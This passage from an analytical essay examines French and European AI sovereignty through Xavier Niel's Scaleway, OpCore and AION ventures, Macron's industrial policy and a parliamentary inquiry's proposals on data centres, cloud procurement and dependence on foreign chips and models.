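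Electricity is often the worse obstacle. In the most saturated areas around Paris, connecting a data centre to the grid can take up to nine years, longer than the permits and the building work, according to Loupia (2026), in *Pourquoi faut-il jusqu'à neuf ans pour raccorder un data center en Île-de-France*. Part of the queue consists of phantom projects, whose developers have requested power they may never use. The Montereau site, an old power station, already has heavy transmission lines, and the state has put it on a fast track for connection. The project is therefore an odd example of entrepreneurs no longer waiting for politicians. Niel's companies supply much of the money and skill, but a state-owned company provides the land and a government programme speeds up the connection.

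### Scaleway's chips and its move north

Scaleway is the part of Niel's compute business that customers can use today. It had almost 5,000 top-range GPUs by February 2025, nearly five times as many as in its first large cluster. Forrester's *ai-PULSE* identifies them as Nvidia H100s. In 2026 Scaleway still advertises "5,000+". That is about half as many as DeepSeek's parent fund bought before the American export controls, although the fund's chips were older, and a twentieth of what the EU plans for one AI gigafactory. If each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, all 5,000 would draw about 7 megawatts, one hundredth of Montereau's maximum.

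Iliad claims 50% growth in its cloud business but declines to publish figures for Scaleway, Lellouche reports. At its conference in October 2026, Scaleway announced a new GPU site in Copenhagen with Nvidia's newer B300 chips, according to Telecompaper's *Scaleway plans GPU Zone in Denmark and supercomputer in Sweden* (2026). It will also build a supercomputer in Sweden, its first outside France, with MI355X chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival. Scaleway (2026) did not say how many chips the Swedish supercomputer would have.

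The choice of Sweden came six weeks after Reynaud's complaint and seems to reflect dissatisfaction with French permits. Scaleway instead cites Sweden's low-carbon electricity and its AI industry. The first reason is not very convincing, because French electricity is also mostly low-carbon. A supercomputer in Sweden serves European sovereignty as well as one near Paris would, but it does less for anyone who wants the machines in France.

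The switch to AMD addresses Scaleway's dependence on Nvidia, but it does not protect Scaleway against US export controls, which cover both companies. A second supplier should help Scaleway negotiate prices and protect it if Nvidia runs short. Developers write programs for Nvidia's chips with CUDA, Nvidia's own software, which does not run on other companies' chips. AMD's equivalent, ROCm, is open source and supports the common AI programming tools (Marchandon, 2026, *Scaleway to build AMD-powered AI supercomputer in Sweden*). Customers may still need persuading, since an earlier review, SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*, found little European demand for AMD chips at Scaleway.

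The French firm Bull will assemble and maintain the Swedish machine, and Motul, also French, will supply the cooling liquid. The servers come from Taiwan's Giga Computing, and the networking and storage from the American companies HPE and VAST Data. Scaleway has also agreed to offer its "sovereign NVIDIA clusters" through Nvidia's cloud platform, so customers who use that platform depend on Nvidia for access as well as chips.

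 Scaleway presents the arrangement as a convenience, and customers can still rent the machines from it directly.

### Foreign partners and partial control

Of these foreign suppliers and investors, Nvidia and AMD have the most power, because Scaleway and Montereau would slowly fall behind without new chips. The American investors have less. Schmidt helped found Kyutai, but he cannot recall models the lab has already published. Lightspeed could press Mistral to accept a takeover, but it would have to win over the founders and the other shareholders.

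Niel's seats on the boards of KKR and ByteDance create a conflict of interest, though they give foreigners no power over his companies. KKR co-owns CyrusOne, an American data-centre company that, like OpCore, competes for tenants in Europe. ByteDance develops AI models, including the one behind Doubao, a popular Chinese chatbot, while Niel has invested in Mistral. He can leave the room when such a conflict comes up, but because a director owes loyalty to the company, he cannot argue for European independence there as freely as he can in an interview.

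His defenders can reply that controlling some layers is worthwhile even without controlling them all. Scaleway's own aim, for example, does not require European chips. The company promises customers "technological autonomy", which it defines as the ability to choose, develop and operate technology from Europe (Le Maistre, 2026, *Iliad's Scaleway bangs the digital sovereignty drum*).

France's Health Data Hub, which gives researchers access to medical records, originally ran on Microsoft's cloud. In 2026 it chose Scaleway to support its move to a sovereign one. An American cloud company may have to hand over the records it hosts, but an American chip designer has no access to the records on a computer it has sold. Changing cloud supplier is therefore enough to remove that risk, even though the new machines will still contain foreign chips.

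The same holds for a sudden cut-off. Scaleway hosts Meta's Llama and models from DeepSeek, and in 2026 it added GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model. A customer using one of these would have had no interruption when Anthropic's best models became unavailable in June.

Scale is the weak point of this reply. If one copy of a large open model needs eight GPUs and can serve 200 people at once, Scaleway's 5,000 GPUs could run 625 copies and serve 125,000 people at a time, provided every other customer gave up its machines. That might be enough for hospitals and ministries in an emergency, but it would not be enough for French business. Programs that work on their own for hours would also use up the capacity much faster than people asking questions.

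## Macron's AI strategy and the dispute over industrial policy

Niel tells people to stop waiting for politicians, but President Emmanuel Macron has pursued much the same cause for nine years. Macron uses industrial policy, which is state action that favours chosen industries or firms through subsidy, procurement, regulation or investment. Most of the money he has announced for AI does not come from the French state.

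### From Station F to the Paris summit

Macron took office in May 2017 promising to turn France into a "startup nation". He created a fast-track visa for technology workers and committed billions in public funds to entrepreneurs, Walt reports. Weeks after his election he opened Station F, a campus on which Niel had spent €250 million. It gave the new president a showcase, though Niel had started it in 2013, under François Hollande. A national AI strategy followed in 2018, with €1.5 billion of public money through 2022.

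In February 2025 Macron hosted the AI Action Summit, a meeting of world leaders and technology executives in Paris, and announced €109 billion for AI in France. Private investors had pledged the money, although Lennighan reported it as money the country would spend. According to Cyrielle Chatelain's summary of her parliamentary inquiry, €95 billion of the total is for data centres, and much of the capital comes from the United Arab Emirates, Canada, the United States, Britain and Japan. Iliad's €3 billion plan, announced alongside the summit, is less than 3% of the €109 billion.

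The European Commission launched a €200 billion plan at the same summit. *European Startups and Generative AI* (Le Picard, 2025) reports that €50 billion of that would be public money, including €20 billion for very large AI data centres.

Niel's documented role that week was as a host. Station F held the after-party, a day of talks that ended in a late-night rave. The American vice-president, JD Vance, had attacked European technology rules a few hours earlier and said the United States intended to stay ahead. Niel then brought Macron and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, into the building under police escort, and the three talked backstage. Altman was a guest of honour at an event whose speakers urged the audience to build big technology companies in Europe, and those companies would have to beat OpenAI.

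### European preference and Japanese money

Macron's language became more protective in June 2026. On 16 June, four days after the US order that cut off access to Anthropic's best models, the government began giving AI tools to the whole civil service. Imperatrice (2026), in *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires*, reports that the government barred staff from using ChatGPT and similar services, to protect sensitive data, and required them to use a French model instead. A rollout of that size takes months to prepare, so the US order can hardly have caused it, though the order made the policy easier to defend.

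Macron closed the week with a speech at VivaTech, the annual technology fair in Paris. *Emmanuel Macron appelle à soutenir l'open source* (Lellouche, 2026) reports that he asked Europeans to "prefer European tech" and to develop alternatives to American and Chinese products. He also discussed new French investment.

The largest sum that season came from SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, which committed up to €75 billion to develop and operate 5 gigawatts of AI data centres in France, starting with 3.1 gigawatts in the north for about €45 billion. *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the commitment as the centrepiece of a government investment summit where companies pledged €93 billion across 71 projects.

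Five gigawatts is more than three times the capacity of all French data centres at the end of 2025. The full plan would cost at least $250 billion at the price per gigawatt that Nvidia's chief executive has given, so, as at Montereau, someone else will presumably have to provide most of the chips.

Macron said the projects would make France "by far the leading country hosting data centres". A SoftBank data centre changes where the machines are. That may be good policy, as may the rule that gives civil servants a French assistant, but only the rule follows from a preference for European technology, because it changes who supplies the state.

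### What Niel's access proves

Walt writes that Macron listens to Niel, and quotes a Paris communications consultant whose impression is that Niel is at some points the more powerful of the two. Nobody appears to have proved Niel's influence by documenting a decision in his favor that would have gone differently without him.

Some evidence suggests that the government has not favoured Niel or European companies. Mistral's Arthur Mensch sat on the expert committee that advised the government on generative AI in 2023 and 2024, but Niel did not. The fast track for grid connections, which helps Iliad's planned site at Montereau, is open to any project above 400 megawatts, including SoftBank's. A government task force on data centres helps 57 companies, half of them from outside Europe, find land and deal with officials. Philippe Latombe, who chaired the National Assembly inquiry, wanted only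 European companies to qualify for a special legal status for major projects. He lost, and the inquiry's summary attributes his defeat to lobbying by large American companies.

If Niel had decisive influence over Macron, his French data-centre business would probably have obtained better terms than its foreign competitors. But Niel may never have asked for them, because OpCore rents space to hyperscalers and could lose money under rules against foreign customers. Macron and Niel may also already agree that France needs more start-ups and more computing, so neither would have to persuade the other.

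### The AION bid

Iliad does ask for public support in one case. In May 2026 Iliad and Scaleway joined six other organisations in AION, a consortium that wants to build one of the EU's AI gigafactories in France. The others are the investment firm Ardian, the consultancies Artefact and Capgemini, the computer maker Bull, EDF and Orange. Kyutai and OpCore are among the partners outside this core group, so AION includes four organisations that Niel controls or helped found.

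According to EDF's announcement, European companies need large amounts of affordable computing power under European control, and France can supply it using low-carbon electricity. Iliad's chief executive, Thomas Reynaud, said that Europe could not depend on infrastructure "designed, financed and operated elsewhere". The consortium promises "complete control" of everything from hardware to software, though Bull's chief executive spoke more cautiously of a mostly European supply chain. The partners include two French chip designers, SiPearl and VSORA, but neither has supplied AI chips on anything near the scale a gigafactory needs, so AION would almost certainly have to import most of its processors.

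In its 2025 proposal for the scheme, the Commission offered to pay up to 17% of the capital cost of a site's computing equipment if the host country paid at least as much. On €5 billion of equipment, that would mean €850 million from the EU, the same from France and €3.3 billion from private investors. The French state owns EDF and part of Orange, so it would be supporting a consortium in which it already has an interest.

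AION does not appear to have won a site yet. Kaltheuner and Saari (2026) say the whole programme is struggling with funding gaps, uncertain demand and governance problems. Their analysis appears in *How AI Keeps Europe Hooked on US Cloud*, a series published with the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies.

### Models, adoption and the cloud

Le Picard, who works at the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri), thinks Europe gets the least for its money by training ever larger models. Earlier digital technology raised productivity only after companies changed their processes and trained their staff, and he expects the same of AI. He therefore sees Europe's best chances in tools for developers and in applications for industries it knows well, such as cars, aerospace and biotechnology. In his view, a race for national models would mainly benefit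 Nvidia, which expected nearly $10 billion in 2024 from countries that wanted their own models.

The rising cost of training leading models has strengthened Le Picard's case. He cites a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive that training one could cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026. Mistral's record funding round of €3 billion would not cover that. Le Picard would still keep Mistral as Europe's champion and put the remaining effort into adoption.

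One reply is that adopting AI currently means adopting American products. In a French survey cited by the inquiry, ChatGPT accounted for 79% of households' use of consumer AI tools. Kaltheuner and Saari add that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic distribute their best models through Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so a subsidy that helps a French factory use AI may well end up as revenue for an American cloud company. A government could reduce this problem by subsidising adoption only where the customer can switch to another model. Le Picard was also writing more than a year before Washington showed it could cut off a model overnight.

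Kaltheuner and Saari's argument also poses a problem for builders. Training a model is a single large job, but running it for customers goes on for years and needs machines that are close to users and always available. They accuse policymakers of "handover blindness", meaning that governments pay for the training and ignore where the finished model will run, so Europe could train a model in a gigafactory and then sell it through Amazon.

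One example is DeepL, a German translation company that had made privacy and its own European servers a selling point. In April 2026 it told paying customers that it would also process their data on Amazon's cloud, because live voice translation needed fast service around the world and no European provider could offer that. French buyers who chose DeepL to avoid American companies now have Amazon in their supply chain.

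European cloud companies cannot easily respond, because they have to buy expensive GPUs before they have the customers to use them. A hyperscaler with idle chips can use them for its own products. In June, Kaltheuner and Saari judged Scaleway to be ahead of its European rivals in offering large open-weight models, but they noted that Scaleway's best-known customer, Mistral, was building its own data centres with Nvidia's support.

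Damien Lucas, Scaleway's chief executive, seems to accept that cloud and models belong together. He said Scaleway's role in AION would be to provide an open, interoperable cloud and AI platform for companies, researchers and public bodies. Kaltheuner and Saari disagree with him about demand. They doubt that European customers will follow the supply he is promising, and warn that the only tenants large enough to fill new European capacity may be the leading American labs.

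The state could provide some of that demand. On 26 March 2026, the economist Cristina Caffarra and the entrepreneur Yann Lechelle, a former head of Scaleway, gave evidence to the National Assembly for EuroStack, an association that campaigns for public bodies to buy European technology (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 14*, 2026). French public bodies quadrupled their orders through the state's main cloud contract between 2022 and 2025. About half of central government's orders in 2025 went to suppliers with SecNumCloud, a French security label designed partly to protect against foreign law. But orders through the contract totalled only €84 million in 2025, about 2% of what OpCore wants to invest at Montereau.

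### Managing dependence

The think tank Digital New Deal studied 25 national AI strategies and concluded that sovereignty is largely an illusion. According to Electron Libre's *AI*, most countries remain "structurally dependent" on a few suppliers of GPUs, cloud services and models despite heavy investment, and the think tank advises them to manage that dependence. Its founder, Olivier Sichel, runs the Caisse des Dépôts, the state-owned financial institution that co-owns France's public investment bank.

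Advocates reply that such dependence is hard to manage once it sets in. Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, argued in June that missing out on AI would leave Europe with a "cognitive, industrial and, ultimately, strategic" dependence deeper than its dependence on imported energy (quoted in Journal du Net's *Souveraineté de l'IA*, 2026). He may be right about the danger, but that doesn't make independence easier to achieve.

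The inquiry offers a better reply because it collected figures. French suppliers provide 69% of the ministries' applications whose failure could endanger public order or lives. The state and other public bodies spend about €1.5 billion a year on software from outside Europe, and Chatelain estimates that they could replace €1 billion worth of that software today. The gendarmerie, which moved to open-source software over two decades, now has Microsoft Office on fewer than 2% of its workstations.

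These figures concern ordinary software, which is much easier to replace than a GPU or a frontier model, but they suggest that "managing dependence" could mean a good deal of substitution. A country might reasonably give up on making its own chips and still refuse to rely on one American company for all its office software.

### Foreign capital and higher prices

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, complained at VivaTech about "sovereignty washing", in which companies call products sovereign even though they do nothing for resilience. He also thinks that countries cannot each build their own model and that democracies should share a few champions (AFP's *Europe risks ‘total irrelevance’ without sovereign tech*). Cohere hopes to be one of them. It sells sovereign AI to European governments and has agreed to buy the German developer Aleph Alpha, so Gomez has a commercial interest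 in a definition of sovereignty that allows for a Canadian supplier.

The inquiry's electricity figures support the complaint. Data-centre developers have reserved almost 15 gigawatts of grid capacity in France, equal to 24% of the country's nuclear capacity. Specialised French or European companies hold only 9% of the reserved capacity. Property companies and investment funds account for more than 60% of the capacity under development, and Chatelain expects them to lease much of it to hyperscalers, which can sign the largest contracts. At the Marseille sites of Digital Realty, an American company, 60% to 70% of customers already come from outside Europe.

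A defender of Macron could answer that France has spare electricity but little capital, and that foreign owners of data centres at least pay for construction and power. But once built, a 100-megawatt site employs only a few dozen people, and if its owner and customers are American, most of the profit and all of the control are outside France.

Buyers have a different complaint, that sovereignty will raise the prices they pay. In March 2026, 25 heads of European cloud companies asked the EU to write ownership and "effective control" tests into its planned Cloud and AI Development Act, according to *European AI Sovereignty Meets the Silicon Shortage* (2026) by ICLE, an American think tank generally sceptical of regulation. Barczentewicz (2026) summarises the brief he wrote for ICLE in *Build, don't block*, and argues that a strict law would place most of its costs on European users and probably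 fail to put their data beyond the reach of foreign courts.

Whether a higher price is worth paying depends on what would happen if the service stopped. A hospital that spends €1 million a year on cloud services would pay an extra €200,000 if a European supplier charged a fifth more. That would roughly pay for itself if the hospital faced a one-in-twenty chance each year of a cut-off that would cost it €4 million. For the system that takes canteen bookings, the higher price is almost certainly not worth paying. This is a reason to require European suppliers for critical services rather than impose one rule on everybody.

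RUSI's *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty* warns that companies sheltered from global competition may become uncompetitive even if they grow large within Europe. It adds that EU leaders have nevertheless decided that dependence is now worse than acting. Dependence is also expensive, since customers who cannot leave a supplier have to accept any price increase, and Chatelain counts rising software prices as a growing threat to French companies.

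### Niel's commercial interest

Niel's companies would gain from many of these policies. Procurement rules that favour European clouds would send customers to Scaleway, and a French gigafactory would bring subsidies to a consortium that includes Iliad. Reynaud has also lobbied for faster permits. These interests are a reason to check Niel's and Reynaud's arguments against the views of people with no financial stake, though they don't make the arguments wrong.

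This interest is also in some tension with Niel's appeal to entrepreneurs, and the tension predates AI. Free became a mobile operator because the French regulator awarded a fourth licence over the objections of the three established companies. That was a kind of industrial policy, and it helped a newcomer compete with incumbents.

Scaleway can claim to be a newcomer next to Amazon, but within France its parent, Iliad, is a large group allied with Orange and EDF. A small cloud company competing for the same public contracts might see AION as just another alliance of incumbents. Public support is easier to justify when small firms can compete for it on equal terms. The United States, which built much of its technology industry on public contracts, is supposed to make at least 23% of federal purchases from small businesses.

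### The inquiry's alternative

Chatelain belongs to the Ecologist group, which asked for the inquiry after Donald Trump's return to office. The inquiry heard 112 people between February and July 2026. The 18 recommendations and 29 proposals are her own, and the government does not have to follow them.

Some of Chatelain's proposals would suit Niel. She wants a European preference in public purchasing and a full ministry for digital affairs. She also wants the state to hold a "golden share" in Mistral, which would let it veto the sale of strategic assets while still allowing foreigners to invest. French law doesn't permit this for a company founded after 2018. Her plan would also require the public investment bank, which held 2% of Mistral in July, to own 5%. Chatelain describes the cost as manageable, but at Mistral's September valuation the other 3% would cost about €630 million.

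Other proposals would hurt Niel financially. One would require start-ups sold to a buyer outside Europe to repay their seed subsidies and research tax credits, whereas Niel only asks founders not to sell. Repayment would reduce what his fund, Kima Ventures, earns when one of its roughly 1,450 companies is sold to an American buyer.

The data-centre proposal could be worse for Iliad. Chatelain asks for a moratorium on projects by non-European companies, property developers and investment funds, and on any project not intended for European users. A private equity firm owns half of OpCore, which has named no tenants for Montereau. Read literally, the moratorium could stop Montereau, the largest AI site Niel's group has planned. For later projects, she suggests public control, possibly through a state-controlled investment company.

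Niel blames Europe's weakness on too little ambition and too few start-ups, while Chatelain blames it on the dominance of a few American companies and denies that Europe has too much regulation. She argues in *Une enquête sur nos vulnérabilités* that independence rests on "two legs", strong rules and a solid industry. She opposes any loosening of EU privacy law, including changes that would make it easier to train AI on personal data. Such changes might help Mistral and Kyutai, but she expects the largest platforms to gain most because they hold the most data.

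She is also wary of national champions. Her summary quotes Henri Verdier, a former French digital ambassador, as saying that it is not enough "to change the nationality of the tyrant". She would rather fund digital commons, which are software and standards that anyone may use and improve and that no company owns. Her plan includes a foundation and a fund to maintain them, and would require state purchasers to choose open-source software from 2030.

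Kyutai comes closest to this among Niel's projects, since it gives its models away. But Chatelain wants France to enforce a definition of open-source AI that requires developers to describe all their training data and where it came from. Kyutai's vague account of Moshi's training audio probably wouldn't meet that definition.

The Senate has opened its own inquiry into cyberattacks and digital dependence at the request of the centrist senator Nathalie Goulet (Bador-Fritche, 2026, *Cyberattaques : le Sénat lance une commission d’enquête*). The inquiry began at the end of November 2026 and has six months to finish, so any proposals will probably go to Macron's successor.
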